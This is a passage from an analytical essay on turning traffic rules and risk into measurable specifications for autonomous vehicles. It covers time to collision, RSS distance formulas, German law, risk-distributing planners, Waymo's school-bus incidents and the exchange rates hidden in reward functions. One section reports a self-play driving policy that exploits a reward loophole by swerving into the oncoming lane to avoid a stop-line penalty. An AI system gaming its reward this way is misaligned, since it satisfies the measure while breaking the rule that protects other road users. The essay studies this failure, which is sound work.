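$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{closing}}}$$

Suppose in case E the car is on the wrong side of the line at 30 km/h, and the oncoming car is 50 metres away at 50 km/h. The gap is closing at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.25 seconds. Nolte and colleagues report that the German regulation requires more than 3 seconds at intersections unless the manufacturer carries out a systematic safety evaluation. By that threshold, the cars in E would be too close, although E doesn't take place at an intersection.

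In case P there is no time to collision, because the car and the pedestrian would miss each other by centimetres if both kept going straight. Measuring only the distance along the road, and ignoring the sideways gap, would make the time fall towards zero whenever a car passed a pedestrian, even two metres away. Tailgating can also leave no time to collision. If two cars are five metres apart and both travelling at 108 km/h, the gap is not shrinking, but the car behind could not stop in time if the one ahead braked.

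### The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) framework in 2017. RSS derives minimum distances, along the road and sideways, from a worst-case analysis rather than assuming that everyone keeps going as before (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, *Balancing Progress and Safety*, 2025).

For one car following another, the worst case begins when the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind, travelling at $v_r$, needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at $a$ during that time. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$, the least braking it guarantees, and needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / (2b_{\min})$ to stop. The car ahead, braking from $v_f$ at the maximum rate $b_{\max}$,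 travels $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$. The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

For two cars travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, the required gap is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres. This uses illustrative values of one second for the response time, 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, 4 for the guaranteed braking and 8 for the hardest possible braking. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula has almost the same structure but gave 11 metres at the same speed, because they assume a faster reaction and harder braking by the car behind.

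For two vehicles heading towards each other, the gap must cover both stopping distances. With the same values, the car in E needs about 23 metres to stop and the oncoming car about 46, so 50 metres is too little. (The full framework lets the car in its proper lane brake more gently than the one on the wrong side, which would increase the required gap.)

The sideways calculation covers how far two road users might drift towards each other. Suppose the car in P holds its line exactly. The pedestrian might accelerate towards it at 1 metre per second squared for one second, then slow at the same rate until the drift stops. Each phase covers half a metre, so the required gap is one metre. This happens to match the distance that German courts expect drivers to keep from oncoming pedestrians. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the sideways gap and the gap along the road are both too small.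 If one small gap were enough, no car could pass anyone.

### Risk as probability times severity

Neither time to collision nor RSS takes account of how likely a crash is or how bad it would be. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of the two. Nolte and colleagues quote an international guide for safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest combination is multiplication:

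$$\text{risk} = p \times s$$

If several kinds of harm are possible, the products are added. The probability of harm depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how long the vehicle is in a setting where it could hurt someone, and whether anyone can still prevent the harm.

The last factor distinguishes E from P. An oncoming driver can brake, but a pedestrian who sways towards a car ten centimetres away has no time to correct the mistake. Suppose the oncoming driver fails to brake in time once in a thousand cases and the pedestrian, as before, sways into the car's path once in a hundred passes. Suppose also that a head-on crash is four times as severe as an injury to the pedestrian.

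| Measure | Case E | Case P |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2.25 s, below 3 s | None |
| RSS | 50 m available, 69 m required | 0.1 m available, 1 m required |
| Risk | 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

Time to collision flags E but not P. RSS flags both but does not rank them, because a 19-metre shortfall along the road cannot be compared with a 90-centimetre shortfall sideways. Multiplying probability by severity makes P two and a half times as bad as E, but E would be twice as bad as P if a head-on crash counted twenty times as much as an injured pedestrian. The probabilities also depend on predictions, so a planner that underestimates how much pedestrians sway will calculate too low a risk for P.

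The measures also resemble different legal forms of danger. A very short time to collision indicates something close to a near-accident. RSS can classify a gap as dangerous long before that, for instance when a car follows another at 80 metres on a quiet motorway, so in practice it often bans driving that is typically dangerous. A risk measure can include people the car has not detected, provided developers estimate how likely they are to be there.

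### Objections to RSS

RSS rules out a crash only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. The car ahead in the motorway example might hit a stationary truck and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. A car following at 103 metres and braking at the guaranteed 4 metres per second squared would then hit it at about 76 km/h. Defenders of RSS can reply that 4 is only the minimum, and that a car braking at 8 would stop after 95 metres, just in time. They can also point out that a system that assumed no such limits could not drive at all, because any oncoming car might swerve across the line.

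The limits are also meant to settle who caused a crash. If a car keeps its distances and responds correctly, the cause is whoever exceeded the limits. But a developer also has to prevent crashes that would be somebody else's fault. A child who runs into the road faster than the limits allow for can still be injured, and German law requires drivers to rule out any danger to children. Developers can assume more erratic movement for children than for adults if the car can tell them apart.

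The choice of values is harder to defend, because the framework supplies only the formula. Raising the guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared reduces the required gap from 103 metres to 60, and raising it to 8 reduces the gap to 39. Shortening the pedestrian's drifting phase from one second to half a second reduces the sideways gap in P from a metre to 25 centimetres. A car that passed at 30 centimetres would then comply with RSS but still be far closer than the courts allow.

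Any rule about distance depends on such assumptions. RSS has the advantage of making them explicit, so a regulator can inspect or set them, whereas a legal term like "reasonable" leaves them unstated until a case goes to court. But rain, a steep hill or a heavy load changes how hard a car can brake, so fixed values will be too cautious in some conditions and too optimistic in others. If the values change with conditions, the car has to estimate the grip of the road, and the guarantee depends on that estimate.

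Caution creates problems for everyone else on the road. At 108 km/h, a motorway lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,000 cars an hour if the gaps between them are 103 metres, and almost 2,500 if the gaps are 39 metres. An autonomous car must also fall back to restore its gap each time another driver cuts in. Nolte and colleagues warn that overly cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility, and one respondent told the Department for Transport that it might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

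Developers can reduce the conflict by giving the car time to restore a gap after someone cuts in, as Maierhofer and colleagues do. They can also treat the RSS distances as one graded penalty among others, as Abouelazm and colleagues do in their training reward. The distances then no longer guarantee anything, because enough reward for progress can outweigh the penalty.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

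In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to wait until the signals end. Children may be crossing, and the bus may hide them. The rule nevertheless applies when no child is there, which makes passing the bus a textbook case of abstract endangerment. It can be written without any reference to children:

$$G(\text{bus signalling} \Rightarrow \lnot\,\text{passing bus})$$

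Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble following this rule. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for a software fault, which it said it had fixed in every affected vehicle by 17 November. These dates come from NHTSA's filing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

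Waymo's cars could pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A specification modelled on the stop sign would not catch this, because a car may drive on after standing still for three seconds at a stop sign. The specification for school buses has to require the car to stay stopped for as long as the bus is signalling.

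On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the fix. The query is meant to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, began its own investigation earlier that year, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

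A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still break a rule meant to protect children who are hidden from view. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the incidents it covered would not count against the company if judged by harm alone. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, covering the period up to January 2025, in which the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

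Time to collision would also miss most such incidents, because it requires a detected person on a collision course. RSS could cover them only if its developers assumed that a child might step out from behind the bus and assumed a speed for that child. The formula above needs no such assumption, but it treats every violation alike. The Straits Times reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Whether that student was in concrete danger depends on how close the car came and how fast it was going. A program would have to check both the bus's signals and the distance to the student to distinguish this incident from a pass with nobody near the bus.

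Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and an authority to act on it, so the absence of citations does not show that the cars have stopped passing buses. Bot Mutiny says NHTSA's total count of incidents is hidden from the public, so outsiders cannot work out how the rate has changed.

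## Serious harm: severity, fault and the protection of life

In case H, the car drives exactly as in P, but the pedestrian sways towards it and suffers a serious injury. For a human driver in Germany, the injury turns an administrative offence into the crime of negligently injuring someone, which carries up to three years in prison under section 229 of the criminal code. If the pedestrian dies, the crime is negligent killing, and the maximum rises to five years under section 222.

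### Offences defined by their result

Legal systems define serious injury differently. In England and Wales, driving offences involving serious injury use the general criminal standard of grievous bodily harm, which means really serious harm. German accident statistics count people as seriously injured if they spend at least 24 hours in hospital, even just for observation, but not if they go home the same day with a broken wrist.

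Sections 222 and 229 require prosecutors to prove that the driver's negligence caused the death or injury. Other offences punish driving that is already criminal more severely if it causes serious harm. In Britain, dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison, but the maximum is life if it causes a death. Illegal street racing in Germany also carries a higher maximum sentence if it causes a death.

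Section 315c, on endangering road traffic, has no such step. Mitsch (2026), a professor of criminal law, criticises this gap in *Defizitärer Schutz menschlichen Lebens im Verkehrsstrafrecht*. His example is a crash in Thuringia in April 2023 that killed seven people and seriously injured three. The driver who negligently caused it faced at most five years in prison, because neither section 222 nor section 315c goes higher. Mitsch supports a proposal for a new offence of causing death by endangering traffic, with a minimum sentence of one year. He would also drop the requirement of ruthless disregard from section 315c, which would remove one obstacle to applying its standard to a machine.

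All these offences require wrongful conduct as well as harm. If a pedestrian stumbles out from behind the van and a careful driver cannot stop in time, the driver commits no crime. The vehicle's keeper must generally still pay compensation, because liability under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act does not depend on fault. A specification that treated every serious injury as proof of bad driving would be stricter than the criminal law.

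### P, H and moral luck

The law punishes the driver in H more heavily than the one in P, although both drove in the same way. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in 1976. People commonly think that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they blame a driver who hits someone more than one who just misses.

A specification that scores only outcomes does not penalize P. Such scoring does measure the harm that road safety is meant to prevent. Investigators can also establish that a collision happened, whereas judging the danger in P requires an estimate of how often pedestrians sway. Over many drives, luck evens out. If one pass in a hundred ends in an injury, 10,000 passes will produce about a hundred injuries, and the average score will heavily penalize squeezing past.

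But a test has to be long enough to include those injuries. If a car has a 1% chance of injuring someone on each pass, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 passes without hurting anyone, and testers would need about 300 passes to bring that chance down to 5%. If the true chance of injury were one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 passes. Collecting this evidence on a public road would mean injuring people. Testers can run the passes in a simulator instead, but the results are reliable only if it models pedestrians correctly.

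Scoring conduct penalizes the system for every close pass, including the ninety-nine that cause no harm, and it can learn to stop passing that closely before anyone gets hurt. Scoring conduct is also fairer, because P and H differ only by luck.

However, a score for conduct is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. Suppose developers believe that pedestrians sway into the car's path once in 10,000 passes when the true figure is once in 100. Their car will keep scoring well while it injures people, and they will discover the mistake only from the injuries. A system that treats P and H alike would also give the car no basis for responding differently after a collision, which brings duties to stop and help.

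Developers can score conduct when the car chooses an action and use outcomes to check whether the scores were right. They need to be careful about putting both into one reward, because this can count the same risk twice. Suppose a pass has a 1% chance of causing an injury, and the system receives 1% of the injury penalty for attempting it. If the system also receives the full penalty whenever an injury occurs, its expected penalty is twice the intended amount.

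### How severe is an injury?

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A person with several injuries gets the grade of the worst one, known as the maximum AIS or MAIS. "MAIS3+" means at least one injury graded 3 (serious) or higher. The scale mainly reflects the threat to life, so it can underrate an injury that leaves someone permanently disabled.

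ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electrical and electronic systems, uses broader classes because engineers have to assign them before any crash happens.

| Class | Expected injuries |
|---|---|
| S0 | None |
| S1 | Light to moderate |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |

Engineers combine the severity class with how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could prevent the harm. The result determines how strictly they must develop and test the part. The classes are too coarse for choosing a trajectory, because S3 covers one death as well as ten.

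A planner can use impact speed instead. A car's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of its speed, so going from 20 to 50 km/h multiplies the speed by 2.5 and the energy by 6.25.

Most of this energy stays in the car, which hardly slows down when it hits a person. The amount the body receives is more relevant to the injury. The following values assume that a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian head-on and that both then move at the same speed.

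| Impact speed | Energy of the car | Energy of motion given to the pedestrian | Fall that produces the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 23 kJ | 1.0 kJ | 1.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 52 kJ | 2.4 kJ | 3.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 145 kJ | 6.6 kJ | 8.9 m |

A wing mirror that clips the pedestrian's arm transfers far less energy, and a given amount of energy can break a leg or kill, depending on where it strikes. Still, a car that cannot widen the gap in P can make an injury less severe by slowing down.

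### Human life in the German road traffic act

Severity scales do not determine what a planner should do when every available trajectory will hurt someone or damage something. Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, addresses this case in section 1e(2). The version amended to May 2026 requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance, giving the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not further weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

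A car that can only choose between hitting a person and hitting a parked van must therefore hit the van, and it may not favour a young pedestrian over an old one. Both provisions apply only when there is no harmless alternative. In the street scene the car can wait behind the van, so the act does not permit it to choose between endangering the pedestrian in P and the oncoming driver in E.

The act does not mention numbers of people or require the car to count them. Its ban on weighing people by personal features does not clearly forbid a car from endangering one person instead of two, because counting people does not require any such features. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), in 2017 Germany's government-appointed ethics commission rejected any calculation that offsets one life against another, but conceded that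 reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justified.

The act also doesn't specify how to account for probability. A car might have to choose between a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and the certainty of wrecking a parked car. If the highest priority for life covers even such a small chance, it must wreck the parked car. The act gives no rule for comparing a one-in-10,000 chance of death for one person with a one-in-ten-million chance for each of a thousand people. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 in both cases, but in the first a single person bears all the risk.

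The act ranks life above all other interests but doesn't rank those interests against each other, so developers have to infer that a broken leg matters more than a broken shop window. They also have to decide whether being a passenger in the autonomous car counts as a personal feature.

Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom autonomous cars should save, in a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple constraint to use until there is agreement. Once the software predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not steer into anyone who was not already going to be hurt. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen admit that this may not be the best policy by utilitarian standards, which compare the total harm, but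 consider it defensible and fairly easy to implement. Developers would still have to decide how likely an injury must be before the constraint applies.

### A planner that distributes risk

Dilemmas in which someone is certain to be harmed are rare, but every drive imposes small risks on other people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) presents a planner that distributes these risks explicitly.

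For each candidate trajectory, the planner estimates the risk to the people in the car and to every other road user it has detected. Each risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where the other road users might go, and the planner calculates how likely they are to overlap with the car's planned position. If a trajectory puts the same person at risk at several moments, the planner uses the largest of these risks, because they are not independent and cannot simply be added.

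The harm estimate begins with the sudden change in speed that road user A would experience in a collision with B:

$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

Here $u$ is the relative speed of the two parties, calculated from their speeds and the angle $\alpha$ between their directions. Because of the fraction, the lighter party's speed changes more. When the 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by 2.4 km/h. In a head-on collision between two equally heavy cars travelling at 30 and 50 km/h, as in E, each car's speed changes by 40 km/h.

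A second formula converts this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The value is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. With invented coefficients of $c_0 = 5$ and $c_1 = 0.1$ per km/h, and no adjustment for the impact area, a pedestrian's harm value rises from 0.04 at an impact speed of 20 km/h to 0.44 at 50 km/h. The harm value grows about tenfold, while the energy grows 6.25-fold.

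The model leaves out age, gender and quality of life, which fits the German ban on weighing lives by personal features. It also leaves out property damage and does not rank death as more severe than a lifelong disability.

The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. It rejects any trajectory above this limit as long as a valid alternative remains, for instance staying behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. Among the valid trajectories, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, lost time and discomfort. If no valid trajectory remains, it considers only risk. Three principles determine most of the risk cost:

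- The Bayes principle uses the average risk across all road users.
- The equality principle uses the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability.

These principles can disagree. Suppose the pedestrian in P has a 1% chance of suffering harm of 0.2, while one person in each car in E has a 0.1% chance of suffering harm of 0.8. The pedestrian's risk is 0.002, and each car occupant's is 0.0008. Setting the remaining risks to zero gives the following costs for the three people:

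| Principle | Case P | Case E |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.00067 | 0.00053 |
| Equality | 0.00133 | 0.00053 |
| Maximin | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first two principles favour E and the third favours P. Their sum with equal weights favours P, because maximin ignores probability and its values far outweigh the others. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce its influence by raising the greatest harm to a power of at least 1. In this example, the exponent would have to reach 32 for the planner to choose E.

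Waiting behind the van would be better than P or E on all three principles, but it would take longer. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.001 would rule out P and still allow E, while a limit of 0.0005 would rule out both and make the car wait. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit or final weights for the principles. They think society should agree on the value and the weights.

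A fourth principle, responsibility, gives less weight to risks to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The planner subtracts part of their risk from the Bayes cost. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that increasing the risk to such people should never lower the total cost, but their published formulas do not guarantee this. The Bayes cost divides the sum of risks by the number of road users, while the responsibility term does not. With three road users, if the planner subtracted more than a third of someone's risk, the sum of these two terms would fall as that risk rose. Dividing both terms by the same number would solve the problem.

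Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner produced much lower risks for others than the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, at little extra risk to the car. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated crashes was about the same with both planners, so the benefit to these groups appears mainly in the planner's own risk estimates. The researchers attribute the mismatch between estimated risk and harm to imprecise estimates and the small number of crashes. The experiment did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

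### Later work on distributing risk

In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced plans to test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can conflict, as they do in the example above.

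Tolksdorf and colleagues add the objection that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the autonomous car, although other road users may have less. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict with confidence that it will not hit them, while the other driver cannot tell where it will go next. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore had their planner also estimate the risk from other road users' points of view, including how unsure they would be about the car's next move.

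In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that balanced both points of view with one that used only the car's. Balancing them raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that used only the other road users' points of view did worst overall, because it put too much risk on the car. As in the Munich study, the other road users did not react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how unsure the other road users were, so the percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has yet checked against real drivers.

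*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the principles in training rather than planning. It includes average risk and equality in the cost function of a learning system, and compares this system with a version that counts only the risk to the car.

### Is a lower total of harm enough?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a whole fleet faces the same question of how harm is distributed, on a larger scale. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, agree that autonomous vehicles should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but they argue that this is not enough. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the additional deaths are among people who may never ride in it.

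Their second objection is that courts judge a driver's negligence by what happened in the particular case, so forty years of perfect driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk and causing a crash. Koopman and Widen would apply the same standard to a computer and hold the manufacturer responsible. Even if its fleet halved the number of deaths, the manufacturer would still be responsible for a car that negligently killed someone at a red light.

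In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a more extreme example. He imagines that autonomous vehicles cut annual road deaths in the United States from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome and thinks it would be right to. He concludes that regulators should set separate minimum standards, including one for total harm, one against shifting risk to vulnerable groups and one for obeying traffic rules. A good result on one standard could not make up for failing another.

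Those who judge by total harm can reply that the 30,000 people who survive in Koopman's example matter as much as the children who die, even though nobody can name them. Koopman and Widen attribute a version of this view to Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 for deploying the technology once it is modestly safer than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect. If Goodall's figures were annual, each month of delay would result in a net 75 additional deaths. A ban on making any group worse off also depends on how regulators define the groups. With enough groups, at least one will almost certainly do worse, if only by chance. Koopman's standard partly avoids this problem because it covers only substantial increases for identifiable groups.

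The argument from delay is weaker if the company could correct the fault quickly. A fleet that keeps running red lights presumably has a defect, and regulators can demand a repair without giving up the technology. But if the extra pedestrian deaths have no known remedy, the case for judging by total harm remains, and Koopman's position requires accepting more deaths overall. He acknowledges that meeting the other standards may at first save somewhat fewer lives.

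Regulators may not know the total when they have to decide. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, when robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over three million miles, so a company's record of no deaths was almost no evidence of how its cars compared with human drivers on fatal crashes. In his later article, which refers to 2026, Koopman still considers the data insufficient for credible conclusions about deaths.

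Injuries are more common, so they give earlier results. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo consider careful comparisons of past crash data a key part of showing whether the technology is safe. Waymo's low rate of crashes that injured pedestrians, if correct, is evidence that its own fleet has not shifted risk to pedestrians. The rate does not show whether the cars drive negligently, as the school bus incidents illustrate.

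The comparison with human drivers can also hide what the driving software contributes. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because its vehicles have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. The software could drive worse than a person would in the same vehicle, and the fleet would still look safer. A fair test would compare the software with human drivers in similarly equipped cars, on similar roads and in similar weather.

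Nolte and colleagues think part of the dispute comes from defining harm too narrowly. In response to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), another paper by Koopman and Widen, they point out that existing definitions of risk can cover more than physical or financial damage. If harm includes violations of values such as legality, running a red light counts as harm even when nobody gets hurt. This would bring negligent driving into the calculation, but if all harms were still added into one total, saving enough lives could outweigh running any number of red lights.

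## Driving rules as numbers: reward functions and benchmark scores

A developer who trains a car with a reward has to decide how many points to deduct for each kind of bad driving. If running a red light deducts 1 point and reaching the next waypoint adds 0.25, running one red light cancels the reward for reaching four waypoints. This ratio is an exchange rate, the amount of one good or wrong that a reward function treats as equal to a unit of another. Developers rarely state their exchange rates, but anyone can work them out from a published reward function. Benchmarks for comparing driving systems also contain exchange rates.

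### A complete reward function

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used self-play to train a driving policy on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually want to use it. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles in the simulator and learn from each other's driving. Each copy receives its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others make little effort to avoid them.

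| Event or behaviour | Reward | Range of the weight $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | $+0.25$ | Fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | $-C$ per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Position in the lane | $C\,(-x+0.05\,e^{0.5-x})$ per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
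| Direction of travel | $C\,\big(\min(\cos\alpha,0)+0.0025\,(1-\tfrac{2\lvert\alpha\rvert}{\pi})\big)$ per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving at 2.5 m/s or more | $+0.00025\max(\cos\alpha,0)$ per step | Fixed |

A step lasts a tenth of a second. Here $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second, $\alpha$ is the angle between the car and the lane, and $x$ is the distance in metres from the car to its preferred position, which lies within 30 centimetres of the lane's centre. The position term applies only while the car points within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. A collision with a weight of at least 0.5 also ends the drive.

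Only the red-light term corresponds directly to a specific traffic rule. The terms for position and direction are substitutes for the rules on keeping to one's lane and not driving against the traffic. The list omits speed limits, solid lines, stop signs and priority. It covers harm by penalizing collisions, more heavily at higher speeds, but it does not cover endangerment.

Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum in their tests. Running a red light then deducts 1 point, which equals the reward for four waypoints, or about twenty seconds of driving at the speed limit. A collision at 36 km/h (10 m/s) deducts 2 points, the same as running two red lights. Those 2 points don't include the waypoints that the car can no longer collect because the drive has ended.

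### The van in the lane, in points

These weights also assign a value to each case in the street scene. The values assume that the car drives at 30 km/h, that it spends four seconds in the oncoming lane when it passes the van on the left, and that the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the lane it is currently in. In P and H, the car is half a metre off its preferred position for two seconds. The published list mentions only collisions with vehicles, so the value for H treats the pedestrian as a vehicle.

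| Case | Reward |
|---|---|
| W: waits half a minute | 0, but the car misses about six waypoints worth 1.5 |
| L: crosses the line on an empty road | −1.0 |
| E: crosses the line and makes an oncoming car brake | −1.0 |
| P: squeezes past the pedestrian | −0.02 |
| H: hits the pedestrian | −1.9, and the drive ends |

L and E receive the same reward because the discomfort of braking hard lowers only the other driver's reward. P carries almost no penalty. If the pedestrian sways into the car's path on one pass in a hundred, the risk of a collision adds about 0.02 to the expected penalty for squeezing past. Even if a collision also ended the drive and made the car lose another 10 points for missed waypoints, the total expected penalty would be only about 0.14. A policy that maximised this reward would therefore squeeze past the pedestrian rather than cross the line or wait.

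### What the cars learned

Sisask and colleagues tested the policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and inspected 110 cases in which it had run a red light. About 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined running a red light differently. In training, the car lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation if the car crosses the line before the light turns red but has not fully entered the junction by then.

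In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line. This is a loophole in the training simulator, where the line covers only the lane that leads into the junction. With the weights above, driving against the traffic loses 0.25 points a second, so a detour of less than four seconds loses fewer points than running the red light. But the reward may not fully explain this behavior, because a larger policy that Apple researchers trained with a very similar treatment of red lights rarely ran them.

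The policy also broke rules that had no term in the reward. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team treated the lines at both as yield lines and set no penalty for crossing them. In most of 117 stop-sign violations, the car drove on because it had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped in the wrong place, and in 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

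To test whether the cars had learned right of way, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one encounter. Self-play had taught the cars to avoid each other, but not which car had the right of way.

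The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. Of those already crossing, it stopped for 14%, drove behind 71% and drove in front of 15%. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding penalties for passing waiting pedestrians and for driving through a junction on red. They have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car has given way at a line, so they cannot yet reward it for doing so.

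### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Researchers had already criticized the weights in published rewards before this work. In a 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and closely examined ten of the reward functions. Nine of these gave enough information to compare a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher score.

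To test the remaining two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash a reward function accepts before it favours staying parked. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, attempting the trip has the same expected return as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

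$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful 10 km trip has a return of +100, staying parked 0 and crashing −900. Then $p = 900/1000 = 0.9$, so driving has the same average return as staying parked when there is one crash for every nine successful trips. The nine trips cover 90 km and the failed one covers 5 km before the crash, for a total of 95 km per crash. A car that crashed every 100 km would therefore score better on average by driving than by staying parked, although no regulator would allow it on the road.

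Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for all nine reward functions and compared it with American crash statistics. Even the strictest function allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers. That estimate is rough, because they obtained it by multiplying the age group's crash risk by 37. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, and they say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

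Matching real driving would require much larger penalties. If the trip is still worth 100 and staying parked 0, a crash must have a return of about −10 million to limit the accepted risk to one crash per million kilometres. At the American death rate that Koopman and Widen cite, one per 74 million miles, a fatal crash would need a return of about −1.2 billion.

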